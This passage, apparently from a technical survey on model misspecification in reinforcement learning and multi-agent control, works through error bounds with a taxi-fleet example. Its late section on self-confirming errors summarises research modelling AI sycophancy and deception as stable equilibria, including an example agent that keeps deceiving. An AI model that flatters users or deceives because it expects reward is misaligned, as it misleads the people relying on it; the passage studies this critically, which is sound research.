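With these constants, a company with a thousand taxis gets a much better guarantee by splitting the fleet into blocks of about 46 than by running it as a whole. The blocks use the same model, so the bound probably grows with $N$ at least partly because the proof adds up the errors of all the arms.

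The guarantee also requires $\delta$ to be small, because the proof relies on the relaxed plan staying unchanged in every state except the one where it mixes charging and driving. For an arm with 10 states whose state depends little on where it started after about 5 steps, one requirement is that $\delta$ be below about 0.0003. If the persistent error is larger than that, the theorem doesn't apply even with unlimited data.

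### Interactions that the model leaves out

Taxis also slow one another down, which a model of a single taxi leaves out. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studies fleets that have to reach a set of destinations. The method learns the expected cost for one vehicle to reach each destination, then assigns vehicles to destinations to minimize the total expected cost. The size of the learning problem does not depend on the number of vehicles.

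If the vehicles do interact, the loss per vehicle over $T$ steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_{t+1} D_t \;+\; 2\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\delta_t + L_{t+1}\,\varepsilon_t\right).$$

The term $\varepsilon_t$ bounds the distance between where a vehicle goes in one step and where the single-vehicle model predicts it will go, given the same action and the same random disturbance. $\delta_t$ is the expected error in the cost of that step. $L_t$ is the most that the remaining cost can change per unit of distance. $D_t$ measures randomness as the largest expected distance between two independent outcomes of the same move.

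Suppose a trip has 20 steps and each block of extra distance adds one minute. If a model that ignores congestion is off by 0.05 blocks in a car's position and 0.02 minutes in its travel time at each step, the second sum is $2 \times 20 \times (0.02 + 0.05) = 2.8$ minutes. If two runs of the same move end 0.3 blocks apart on average, the first sum adds 6 minutes.

Those 6 minutes would remain in the bound even if the cars never interacted. They come from the planning method, which matches cars to destinations using average travel costs, while an ideal planner would account for being able to reassign cars once it sees where they end up. Attributing all 8.8 minutes to missing interactions would overstate what a traffic model could recover.

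The number of cars does not appear in the bound, because Pezzetti and colleagues average costs over the fleet. But if every additional car slows the others, $\varepsilon_t$ and $\delta_t$ grow with the number of cars on the same streets, so estimates of these terms from a trial with 20 cars may be too low for 2,000.

In a simulation of southern Manhattan with 2,087 intersections, the method's policy, trained with 20 vehicles, cut median travel time by 14.8% for a single vehicle and by 21.3% for a fleet of 100, compared with fixed shortest-path routes. Travel times in the simulation depended on road length, road type, traffic lights and random congestion, so the result does not test the bound for vehicles that delay one another.

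### Summaries of other agents' influence

A model can also summarise what the other agents do. For example, the controller of one intersection needs predictions of when cars will arrive from neighbouring streets. Simulating the whole city would provide them but takes too long. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, analyse a faster approach, which combines a model of the local problem with a learned prediction of how the rest of the system influences it.

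Write $u$ for that influence, such as the number of arriving cars, and $I(u \mid h)$ for its probability given the local history $h$. The local transition probabilities are then

$$P(s' \mid s, a, h) = \sum_u I(u \mid h)\, P(s' \mid s, a, u).$$

If the predicted influence is within total variation distance $e$ of the true influence for every history, the predicted local transition probabilities are also within $e$ of the true ones, because averaging cannot increase total variation distance. The simulation lemma then bounds the lost value.

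The paper shows that neural networks trained with cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, are well suited to this task. If a network's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest achievable value by $k$, its average total variation error is at most $\sqrt{k/2}$, so an excess of 0.02 allows an average error of up to 0.1. The analyst observes the cross-entropy but not the excess. A cross-entropy of 0.69 could come from a perfect prediction of arrivals as random as a fair coin toss, or from a poor prediction of arrivals that follow a timetable. The average also covers only the histories in the data, and errors on rare histories can be large even when the average is small.

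The network's input determines the persistent error. Suppose the lights upstream follow a 90-second cycle and the input covers only the last 60 seconds. Some situations that differ over the full cycle will produce the same input, and the network will converge to an average of their consequences. In the experiments, error estimates based on the theory correlated well with the value the controllers actually lost, so the estimates are useful for choosing between summaries, although a correlation does not guarantee that the loss is small.

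### Why the limit model depends on where the data come from

When a model class cannot match the system everywhere, fitting favours the situations that are common in the data. With unlimited data, fitting the linear mean-field model gives the weights with the smallest average squared error over the populations that occurred during data collection. But a planner needs an error bound for the populations its own policy will produce.

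Suppose some choice of weights is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every population. The fitted weights may differ from these. Their error at the worst population is at most

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{2\sqrt d}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi(\mu)\phi(\mu)^\top$ over the data. $\kappa$ is close to zero when some combination of the functions hardly varies from zero in the data, so that its weight is nearly undetermined.

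For a model with the two functions $1$ and $m$, suppose the share of taxis in busy zones was spread evenly between 0 and 1 during data collection. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.066 and the worst error is at most $12\varepsilon$. If the share stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, $\kappa$ is 0.0027 and the bound is $56\varepsilon$. More observations from the same narrow range would not lower this bound.

Large populations tend to produce such narrow data. If thousands of taxis choose independently at random, their choices average out and the population follows nearly the same path each time. In the simulation, the population got stuck in a few regions. When all the taxis based their choices on a shared random signal, it covered a much wider range.

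Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when the planner's own policy moves the system away from the data. Write $\bar e_\pi$ for the model's average total variation error over the states and actions that policy $\pi$ visits in the true system. Applying the recursion behind the simulation lemma to these visits gives

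$$V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\bar e_{\pi^\star} + \bar e_{\hat\pi}\right).$$

The analyst can measure only $\bar e_\rho$, the average error on the distribution $\rho$ that the data came from. A coverage ratio $C_\pi$ relates this to $\bar e_\pi$, the average error under policy $\pi$, through the bound $\bar e_\pi \le C_\pi\, \bar e_\rho$. The ratio is fixed in advance for the comparison policy, but for the learned policy it depends on the fit. It may then be very large, because a planner tends to select actions whose value the model overestimates.

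Ross and Bagnell's method repeats three steps:

1. Fit a model to all the data so far, and plan a policy in it.
2. Collect new data, half from $\rho$ and half by running the new policy in the true system.
3. Add the new data to the old and start again.

Half of each new batch comes from the policy itself, so the model is now also trained to reduce the policy's average error $\bar e_{\hat\pi}$. The sum $\bar e_{\pi^\star} + \bar e_{\hat\pi}$ is at most $2C_{\pi^\star}$ times the average error on the new mixture, and this bound no longer depends on the ratio $C_{\hat\pi}$. The method updates the model with an online learning algorithm whose average prediction loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in the class. If that loss bounds the total variation error, the error floor for the best policy found during these rounds depends on how well one model in the class can fit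 the pooled data.

When $\gamma = 0.9$, the horizon factor is 90. Suppose the average error on the original data is 0.001, the comparison policy has a coverage ratio of 2, and the learned policy has a ratio of 200. The bound on the loss for a single fit is then $90 \times 202 \times 0.001 \approx 18$, which is more than the largest possible value of 10. If one model in the class also has an average error of 0.001 on the pooled data, the repeated fit has a floor of $90 \times 4 \times 0.001 = 0.36$.

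Repeated fitting has two drawbacks. The company has to run imperfect policies in the real system, including some chosen because of errors in the early models. And the best model for the pooled data may be less accurate on the original data than the first fit, since the same small model class has to cover more situations. Ross and Bagnell demonstrated the method on a simulated helicopter, where a bad policy does no damage.

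### When a nearly correct model is not enough

The ratio $C_{\pi^\star}$ remains in the guarantee, which can be a serious problem. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) shows that a simulator that is wrong about only one state-action pair may be useless in the worst case if nobody knows which pair it is. The number of real trials needed to find a good policy can still grow with the number of states, as it would without a simulator.

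For example, suppose a taxi can wait at any of 10,000 street corners, and a simulator gives each corner a 0.5 chance of a passenger. This is correct except at one corner by a stage door, where the chance is 0.9. Nothing in the simulator favors that corner, so a driver searching at random would visit about 5,000 corners before reaching it, and would need several visits to each to tell 0.9 from 0.5. The average error over all the corners is only 0.00004, but the best policy always waits at the corner where the error is 0.4.

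An overestimate would be much easier to fix. If the simulator put the chance at 0.9 for a corner where it is really 0.5, the planner would send the taxi there, find fewer passengers than predicted and correct the estimate. Jiang also gives conditions that exclude the hard cases, and under these conditions the number of real trials need not depend on the number of states. An analyst who relies on a simulator that is "mostly right" should therefore ask whether it could be underestimating a good option, since ordinary use will not reveal that error.

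Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, study errors that are small everywhere. Each action has a list of $d$ features, and its payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function of them. A learner tries a few well-chosen actions, fits the function, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Even if it repeats each trial until all the noise averages out, the fit can magnify the error by $\sqrt d$ when it extrapolates to untried actions. The chosen action is then worse than the best one by at most

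$$2\varepsilon\left(1+\sqrt d\right).$$

With ten drivers and four actions each, a model that adds up a separate contribution from every driver has 31 features, one for the baseline and three for each driver. If leaving out the interactions between drivers changes no payoff by more than 0.05, some model in this class predicts every payoff to within 0.05, but the bound on the loss is $2 \times 0.05 \times (1 + \sqrt{31}) \approx 0.66$.

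To guarantee a loss of order $\varepsilon$ whatever the number of features, a learner may have to try essentially every action. Lattimore and colleagues derive this from a construction by Du and colleagues. For the ten drivers, it would mean trying more than a million joint actions. In problems with many steps, more data cannot reduce their bound on the loss below order $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ now bounds the error in the values of actions. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 10, ignoring constants, which is as large as the largest possible value. Adding features to reduce $\varepsilon$ improves this limit only if $\varepsilon$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt d$.

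### What it costs to lower the floor

A richer model class may need only a little more data or a great deal more. With the weather coin, fitting separate biases for dry and wet days has a lower expected squared error than fitting a single bias once there are more than about four tosses. Now suppose the records include the weather and nine other yes-or-no variables, and the modeller, not knowing that the weather is what matters, fits a bias for each of the 1,024 combinations. This model beats a single bias only after about 5,100 tosses, assuming they are spread evenly across the combinations.

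The number of records needed also depends on how many dimensions the population has. With only busy and quiet zones, halving the bin width halves the error within each bin and doubles the number of bins. To halve the sampling error as well, each bin needs four times as many records, so the total rises by a factor of 8. With ten kinds of zone, nine independent shares describe the population. Halving the bin width then multiplies the number of bins by about $2^9$, or 512, and the company needs about 2,000 times as many records. In this case, it is better to find functions that match the true dynamics, as $1$, $m$ and $m^2$ do for the simulated taxis, than to make the bins narrower.

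Better observations can remove a persistent error that would remain with any richer function of the old data. The intersection controller could use the last 90 seconds of traffic instead of 60, which would cover the full cycle of the lights upstream. If it distinguishes four situations every 10 seconds, the number of possible histories rises from $4^6$, or 4,096, to $4^9$, or 262,144, so a table would need up to 64 times as much data. With a sensor on the upstream light, the controller would observe the phase of the cycle directly and might need far fewer records than with a longer history.

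When neither a richer model class nor a better sensor is available, the modeller can change what the model predicts. A one-step model forecasts five hours ahead by applying its one-hour prediction five times, which compounds any error, while a multi-step model predicts the fifth hour directly. *Learning with Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for linear systems. The one-step model has the lower prediction error once data are plentiful, provided the class contains the true system. If the class is wrong because part of the state is hidden, the multi-step model can have a much smaller persistent error.

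For example, suppose the demand for taxis, measured from its average, is the sum of two equally variable parts. One part depends on the weather. Each hour it keeps 95% of its value, and a new random change is added. The other part is fresh noise every hour. The model's only input is the latest total. The best one-step prediction multiplies this total by 0.475. Repeating that step five times multiplies it by $0.475^5$, or 0.024, which loses almost all the information about the weather. The best direct prediction for the fifth hour multiplies the latest total by $0.5 \times 0.95^5$, or 0.39. Its mean squared error is 85% of the variance of demand, compared with 98% for the repeated one-step model. More data would not close this gap, because both figures assume unlimited data.

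A multi-step model used for control also has to predict the effect of every sequence of actions the planner might consider. The number of coefficients in a linear model grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the number of entries in a table grows exponentially. Two agents with four actions each have 16 joint actions, which form 1,048,576 different five-step sequences, and the company would need records of each one.

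## Allowing for agents that change or respond to the controller

The bounds so far assume that the transition probabilities $P$ stay the same while a company collects data, fits a model and runs its controller. Other agents can break this assumption. Drivers learn better routes, leave for a rival, join from other cities or work out how the dispatcher behaves. The logs then no longer describe the current system, and a longer log may just hold more outdated records. The best policy changes too, so a controller that was optimal last year may be suboptimal now.

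Some of these changes, called drift, would happen under any controller. For example, drivers retire and roadworks close streets. Other changes are responses to the controller. If it pays a bonus whenever a district runs short of cars, drivers may learn to log off together until the bonus appears. Discarding old records helps against drift, but it does not reveal how agents will respond to a new controller, because even the latest records from before its launch show them reacting to the old one.

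### Drift and outdated data

Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, study a controller that runs in episodes while the system changes from one episode to the next. In episode $n$, the next state is $f_n(z)$ plus noise, where $z$ is the current state and action. As in M³-UCRL, the model consists of a prediction $m(z)$ and a width $\sigma(z)$, but here it uses only the last $k$ episodes. With high probability, the error in each component of the prediction is at most

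$$\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(z)}_{\text{uncertainty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\xi_k \sum_{s=n-k}^{n-1} \lVert f_{s+1} - f_s \rVert}_{\text{temporal bias}}.$$

The norm measures how much the dynamics changed between two episodes, and $\xi_k$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt k$. The uncertainty term is epistemic and shrinks with more data, while the temporal bias grows as the model uses older data.

The width $\sigma(z)$ does not reflect this bias. In a Gaussian process, it depends on which states and actions the records cover, but not on what happened next. A model fitted to a long, outdated log can therefore have a very small $\sigma(z)$ and still make wrong predictions.

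Iten and colleagues include both terms in their bound on a policy's value. The temporal bias adds the same amount to the bound for every policy, so it weakens the performance guarantee without affecting which policy the planner chooses. To limit this bias, they propose either emptying the data store every $H$ episodes or keeping a sliding window of the most recent $w$ episodes.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the model error with a window of $w$ observations is

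$$\frac{1}{\sqrt w} + 0.001\,w,$$

where the first term is sampling error and the second is the bias from drift.

| Window $w$ | Sampling error | Drift bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
| 63 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 250 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.313 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.032 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w^{3/2} = 500$, so the best window is about 63 observations and the smallest error is about 0.19. A company with a million records can do no better than one with 63, because older records cannot reduce this error. The whole 0.19 therefore belongs in the error floor, even though two-thirds of it is sampling error, which more data would normally remove.

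Collecting records faster does lower the error floor. With ten times as many observations per day, the system drifts only a tenth as much between one observation and the next. The best window is then about 292 observations, and the error is 0.088. The floor falls only with the cube root of the drift per observation, so a strong guarantee requires a very stable system. To bring the model error down to 0.01, the drift would have to be below about 0.00000015 per observation.

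Iten and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for total loss, measured against the best policy for each episode. Leaving out logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the dynamics, the loss over $N$ episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt p} + p^{3/2} D_N,$$

where $p$ is the reset period or window length and $D_N$ is the total drift. If $D_N$ grows only like $\log N$, a suitable $p$ makes the average loss per episode approach zero. But if the system drifts at a constant rate, $D_N$ is proportional to $N$ and no choice of $p$ does so. The encouraging version of the theorem is therefore about systems that gradually settle down.

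In one experiment, a simulated pendulum's motor weakened from the tenth episode until it had lost half its strength. A controller that kept all its data kept losing reward at a steady rate, while controllers with resets or a sliding window adapted. On a real radio-controlled car, the throttle weakened from the 14th episode. By the 30th, the controller with resets could park at the target, but the controller that kept all its data could not. In the simulations with neural networks, the new methods also periodically moved the networks' weights a fifth of the way towards random values, so discarding data may not explain the whole gain.

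These experiments cover only gradual weakening. For changes that repeat, such as the weekly cycle of traffic, a model that includes the day of the week would do better than one that discounts older records, because last Saturday's records predict next Saturday's traffic better than Friday's do.

### Newcomers bring new errors

A population can change even if none of its members do. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) studies a system that repeatedly chooses one of $K$ options for everyone. Each agent has a fixed average reward from each option, between 0 and 1, and the best option is the one with the highest total for the agents present. A new agent $m$ arrives with an estimate of its own rewards, perhaps from a questionnaire, that is wrong by at most $p_m$. The algorithm uses this estimate until the agent's record of rewards becomes more accurate.

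With high probability, the total loss is at most

$$2\sum_{m} p_m \;+\; 2\sum_{m}\min\left\{L_m p_m,\; K p_m + \sqrt{2K\Lambda_m L_m}\right\},$$

where the first sum covers every arrival, the second covers agents who stay beyond their first round, $L_m$ is the number of further rounds that agent $m$ stays, and $\Lambda_m$ is a logarithmic factor. The cost of learning about an agent who stays grows roughly like $\sqrt{L_m}$, so it becomes small per round. The first sum keeps growing for as long as newcomers arrive.

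Suppose ten drivers join each day, each with an entry error of 0.1, and work for that day only. The bound then allows a loss of 2 per day across the fleet, however long the company has been running. Xu also proves that any algorithm choosing one option for everyone loses at least a quarter of that amount in the worst case. Records of past drivers do not help, because in this case their rewards are unrelated to those of the newcomers.

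In a large fleet, newcomers may not change which option is best. If one option leads by 0.1 per driver among 1,000 drivers, its total lead is 100. Ten newcomers who each prefer the alternative by the maximum of 1 would still leave a lead of 90. If one option keeps a clear lead and the estimates become accurate enough to identify it, the loss stops growing.

Similarities between agents can also help. Suppose drivers with similar cars and home districts have similar rewards, and the company knows these features when a driver joins. It can then predict a newcomer's rewards from the records of drivers who have left. Xu's second algorithm does this, and its average loss approaches zero if the population is bounded and rewards vary smoothly enough with the features. The error in predicting newcomers' rewards is then epistemic, provided the features capture everything that affects those rewards.

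Xu compares each choice with the best option for the agents present, so this measure doesn't count the harm of driving agents away. For example, a dispatcher whose decisions made half the fleet quit could still have a loss of zero.

### When the controller causes the change

$P^\pi$ denotes the transition probabilities after the agents have adjusted to policy $\pi$. The suboptimality of $\hat\pi$ is now the difference between the performance of $\pi^\star$ under $P^{\pi^\star}$ and that of $\hat\pi$ under $P^{\hat\pi}$. The earlier bound on planning loss still holds if the analyst measures the model's error for each policy in the system that policy produces.

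Suppose the agents' adjustment to a new controller moves no transition distribution by more than $\nu$ from the one behind the logs. By the triangle inequality, the model error under each policy grows by at most $\nu$. This adds up to

$$\frac{2\gamma\nu}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

to the error floor, or 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.01$. If the comparison policy is the incumbent that produced the logs, the agents have already adjusted to it, so only half of this amount applies. The incumbent's logs alone do not reveal how large $\nu$ is, because they contain no responses to the new controller.

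### Modelling how the agents learn

The modeller can sometimes remove this error by predicting how agents learn instead of treating their responses as fixed. Suppose a company tests an airport bonus on single days, with long gaps between tests, and each test raises the share of drivers going to the airport by 2 percentage points on average. A fixed-response model predicts that a permanent bonus would also raise the share by 2 points. But if drivers keep learning and the share rises by another 2 points each day, it will be 40 points higher after 20 days. The model will then be wrong by 38 points, and more single-day tests would not reduce that error.

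Now suppose that, in the model, the share rises by an unknown amount $\alpha$ on each day of the bonus. We can estimate $\alpha$ from the same tests. If their results typically vary by 1 point, 20 tests give $\alpha$ to within about 0.22 points and the 20-day forecast to within about 4.5 points. Eighty tests halve both errors. Changing the model has therefore made the persistent error epistemic, without requiring a different kind of data.

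*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* develops this idea for planners who offer payments. The agents' joint policy at step $t$ is $\pi_t$, their ordinary rewards are $r$, and the planner adds payments $u_t$. The next joint policy follows

$$\pi_{t+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid \pi_t,\, r + u_t),$$

where $f$ is the agents' learning rule. The agents are "Markovian" because $f$ depends on their current policy and rewards but not on earlier ones. The planner therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with the agents' policy as the state and the payments as the action. The agents' behaviour changes all the time, but the rule behind it does not. The planner doesn't know $f$, but has a finite list of candidates that includes the true one. It gets only one run with the real agents, so it has to learn the rule and steer them at the same time.

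The paper tests this on a game in which two players earn 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter earns nothing and the gatherer earns 4. Without payments, the players may settle on gathering. The planner knows that their average learning rate is 0.7 or 1.0, but not which. The table shows how often the players ended within 0.01 of the highest total payoff, and what the planner paid.

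| Payment strategy | Slow learners (0.7) | Fast learners (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
| Updates its beliefs during the run | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

The planner usually fails when it mistakes slow learners for fast ones, while the opposite mistake only wastes money. The strategy that learns during the run avoids most of these failures and most of the wasted spending.

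### Agents that look the same until payments rise

Some learning rules produce identical behaviour over a wide range of payments. In another experiment from the same paper, ten agents each choose between two actions, and the planner benefits only if all ten choose the first. Some agents are "avaricious", meaning that they learn more slowly once their payments pass a threshold, which can prolong the payments. Each agent's threshold is 0.25, 0.75 or infinite, and agents with an infinite threshold are ordinary agents. This gives $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible populations.

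All these populations behave the same way if every payment stays below 0.25. Even with a million records of small payments, the planner could not tell which population it faces, yet the differences matter as soon as it pays more. This is a coverage problem in payments rather than joint actions.

The paper trains an exploration strategy to choose payments that reveal the agents' types. The strategy identified the types with almost 100% accuracy after 30 steps, while random variation in the payments took more than 300. The task was easier than it would be in practice, because the planner saw a noisy sample of each agent's learning rate at every step.

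The paper also gives a general condition for identifying the true rule. If, whatever the agents are currently doing, some payment makes all the candidate rules predict clearly different behaviour, the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Squaring the number of candidates roughly doubles the number of steps.

Adding a learning rule makes the error epistemic only if the true rule is among the candidates and the planner can use payments that distinguish between them. If an agent's real threshold is 0.5 and that value is not listed, the fit will settle on one of the listed values and stay wrong. The state must also include everything the agents remember. The method would fail on an agent that behaved normally during the 30 test steps and became avaricious afterwards. Finally, the planner needs enough time to use what it has learned, because it cannot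 reset the agents.

### Learning preferences without a learning rule

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, assume only that the agents learn in a way that leaves each with no regret in the long run. This means that each agent's average payoff ends up at least as high as the best single action would have earned. A mediator who doesn't know the agents' preferences infers them from how the agents react to payments.

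For example, suppose a driver prefers trips in town to airport trips by 0.5, and the mediator knows only that the gap is between 0 and 1. It offers 0.25 for each airport trip in one test and 0.75 in another. Town trips remain more attractive when the payment is below the gap, so a no-regret driver will rarely go to the airport in that case and will rarely stay in town when the payment is above the gap. If the driver's total regret after $N$ rounds is at most $\sqrt N$, 256 rounds of each test are enough to show that the gap is between 0.17 and 0.83. Each further pair of tests shrinks the range by at least a sixth.

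Other drivers are learning at the same time, which could confuse the results. The mediator therefore pays each of them 2 to take a chosen action. None of them can gain more than 1 by choosing a different action, so they nearly always take the payment. This also lets the mediator test joint actions that ordinary logs may never contain. The method still needs many rounds, on the order of $Mn^3/\varepsilon^2$ for $n$ agents, $M$ joint actions and an error of $\varepsilon$. For ten agents with two actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 100 million rounds, ignoring constants.

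The mediator can learn from the tests how much an agent prefers one of its own actions to another, given what the others do. It cannot learn how much the agent gains or loses when the others change their actions, because the agent cannot choose between those outcomes. The mediator can therefore predict incentives and compute an equilibrium, but cannot use these tests to measure the agents' total welfare.

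Yorulmaz and Başar combine the tests with an algorithm that steers the agents towards the mediator's preferred equilibrium. After $T$ rounds, the shortfall from that equilibrium's value is of order $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment is of order $T^{-1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the shortfall bound takes about 16 times as many rounds, and halving the payment bound about 256 times.

The method does not assume a known list of learning rules, but its own assumptions may be just as hard to meet. Agents' preferences must stay fixed, and each agent must learn separately in every context the mediator announces, carrying nothing over from earlier contexts. Drivers who remember last month's generous test and hold out for another would violate the second assumption.

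### Models that confirm themselves

A company that always charges the price its model recommends gets data only about that price. Suppose its daily sales at price $p$ are really $12 - p$, so the best price is 6 and the highest revenue is 36. The company's model predicts sales of $a - 2p$. The model's slope is wrong, but the company fits only $a$.

At a price of 4, the company sells 8 units and fits $a = 16$. The model's best price is $a/4$, which is 4, so the company keeps it. Revenue is 32 a day, 4 less than the maximum. The model predicts sales at this price exactly, so further sales at that price never expose its error. At a price of 6, however, it predicts sales of 4, while actual sales would be 6.

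Starting at the best price, 6, doesn't help. The company sells 6 units, fits $a = 18$ and cuts the price to 4.5. It then sells 7.5, fits $a = 16.5$ and cuts the price to 4.125. Repeating this brings the price ever closer to 4.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, call this kind of steady state a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It consists of a strategy, the long-run frequencies of states and actions under that strategy, and a belief about the transition probabilities. The strategy must be optimal under the belief. The belief must put all its weight on the models in the learner's class that are closest to the truth, with closeness weighted by those frequencies. The controller is therefore optimal for the limit model, which best fits the data that the controller generates.

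One of their examples is a worker who doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when jobs are scarce. Suppose job offers arrive with probability 0.8 per month in good times and 0.2 in bad times. If good and bad times are equally common, the average probability is 0.5. But if three-quarters of her searching happens in bad times, she will estimate it at 0.35. She becomes too pessimistic and accepts wages that are too low.

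Esponda and Pouzo show that a learner's steady-state behaviour meets their definition if the learner cares little enough about the future. For patient learners, they also require the learner to think it has nothing left to learn. Without this condition, a patient learner might avoid the action that looks best under its current belief, because the value of experimenting can be negative when actions affect future states, which never happens in static problems. Their theory describes where behaviour can settle, but doesn't guarantee that it will settle.

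Experimenting with prices may not lead the company to the best one if its model is too restrictive. If it charges 4 on half of all days and 6 on the other half but keeps its slope fixed at 2, it fits $a = 17$ and recommends a price of 4.25. If it also estimates the slope, which requires sales at more than one price, it recovers the true demand and finds the best price of 6.

### Self-confirming errors in AI systems

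Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use Berk-Nash theory to explain why AI systems keep showing sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between a sycophantic and an honest answer. Users approve of these with probabilities $p_S$ and $p_H$. The agent's own model has a single parameter $\theta$, which is the predicted chance of approval for sycophancy, and it assumes that the chance for honesty is $1-\theta$. It therefore cannot represent users who usually approve of both. If a share $x$ of its answers is sycophantic, the best fit is

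$$\theta = x\,p_S + (1-x)(1-p_H).$$

Suppose users approve of honest answers 80% of the time and sycophantic ones 60% of the time. An agent that is always sycophantic fits $\theta = 0.6$ and predicts only 40% approval for honesty, so it stays sycophantic. An agent that is always honest fits $\theta = 0.2$ and predicts only 20% approval for sycophancy, so it stays honest. The sycophantic agent's expected approval is 0.2 lower per answer. If the approval rates are instead 40% for honesty and 30% for sycophancy, an agent with either habit predicts higher approval for the other and can alternate forever. The theorem rules out persistent sycophancy only when the approval rate for honesty, $p_H$, is above one half and the rate for sycophancy, $p_S$, is below it.

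The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that the agent puts approval on a single scale. The theorem doesn't show that real AI systems do this. The paper's result on hallucination, where a system confidently states falsehoods, uses the same mathematics with different names for the two actions.

Xu and colleagues compare this agent with one that knows both approval rates and always chooses the better answer, and attribute the difference to misspecification. But an agent with separate estimates of the two approval rates could also stay sycophantic if it began with a low estimate for the honest answer and never tried it. Its model class would contain the truth, so the cause would be a lack of exploration.

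Their model of deception separates these causes more clearly. Suppose honesty earns 6, successful deception earns 10 and getting caught earns −10. Deception is better only if the chance of getting caught is below 0.2. The true chance is 0.3, so honesty is better. If the agent cannot represent a chance above 0.15, its estimate settles at 0.15 however often it gets caught, so it keeps deceiving. If it can represent any chance from 0.1 to 0.5, deceiving for long enough would teach it that honesty is better. An honest agent gets no such evidence, so it may still come to believe that deception would be better.

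Xu and colleagues propose designing an agent's possible beliefs so that none can justify unsafe behaviour. An agent that considers only chances between 0.4 and 0.5 is also misspecified, but it always chooses honesty and loses nothing. As with the action gap, a persistent error matters only if it changes a decision. But this design requires someone to know in advance which errors are safe and to control what the agent can believe.

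The paper also reports behavioural experiments on six model families, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. According to Xu and colleagues, the resulting maps of safe and unsafe behaviour match their theory and rule out standard equilibrium models. Such a match would be evidence that these systems don't act on a correct model of their rewards. It would not show that misspecification is the cause, because bad behaviour can be just as stable in an agent that never explores. It would be more informative if an agent kept alternating between answers when both had low approval rates, since an agent with separate, accurate estimates would settle on the better one.

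## Finding out from data which error is present

A controller can keep making the same mistake because no model in its class matches the real system or because it has too few relevant records. To find the cause, a company can plot a learning curve or compare several fitted models, which takes only existing records and computing time. It can also run randomised trials or compare predicted scores with real outcomes, but these cost more because someone has to act in the real system.

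### Extrapolating a learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of records used to fit it. To produce one, the analyst fits the same kind of model to increasingly large samples from the log and measures the error each time. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Records $n$ | Model error | $1/\sqrt n$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1500 | 0.1000 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |
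| 1,600 | 0.0750 | 0.0250 | 0.05 |
| 6,400 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

All four errors equal $0.05 + 1/\sqrt n$, which suggests a persistent error of about 0.05. Two errors are enough to estimate it if the epistemic part falls like $1/\sqrt n$. Quadrupling the records halves the epistemic part, so doubling the later error and subtracting the earlier one cancels it: $2 \times 0.0625 - 0.075 = 0.05$.

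The same subtraction magnifies measurement errors. If each measured model error is uncertain by 0.005, the estimated limit is uncertain by up to 0.015. The estimate also depends on the assumed rate. The curve $0.38\,n^{-0.21}$ has no floor, yet it passes within about 0.008 of every point in the table. At 25,600 records it predicts an error of 0.045, while the curve with a floor predicts 0.056, so one larger sample could distinguish them if the measurements are precise enough.

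A plateau can also be temporary. Suppose 5% of trips start in one of 10,000 quiet streets, and the model is completely wrong about each street until it has a trip from there. These streets add 0.05 to the average error. A log of 6,400 records contains about 320 such trips, which cover only 3% of the streets, so the curve would look almost the same as the one in the table. But this error is epistemic, and a few hundred thousand ordinary records would remove most of it. Stopping training too early can also produce a plateau, and the analyst can check for this by training the largest fit for longer.

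### Why raw prediction loss has its own floor

Using the table requires measuring the distance between the model and the true system, but the analyst usually sees only the prediction loss. This loss compares predictions with individual outcomes, so even a perfect model has a positive loss if the outcomes are random.

The weather coin lands heads with probability 0.8 on dry days and 0.4 on wet days. Score heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let the loss be the squared difference between the outcome and the predicted probability of heads. If the modeller fits a single bias to $n$ tosses on separate days, the expected loss on a new toss is

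$$0.24\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

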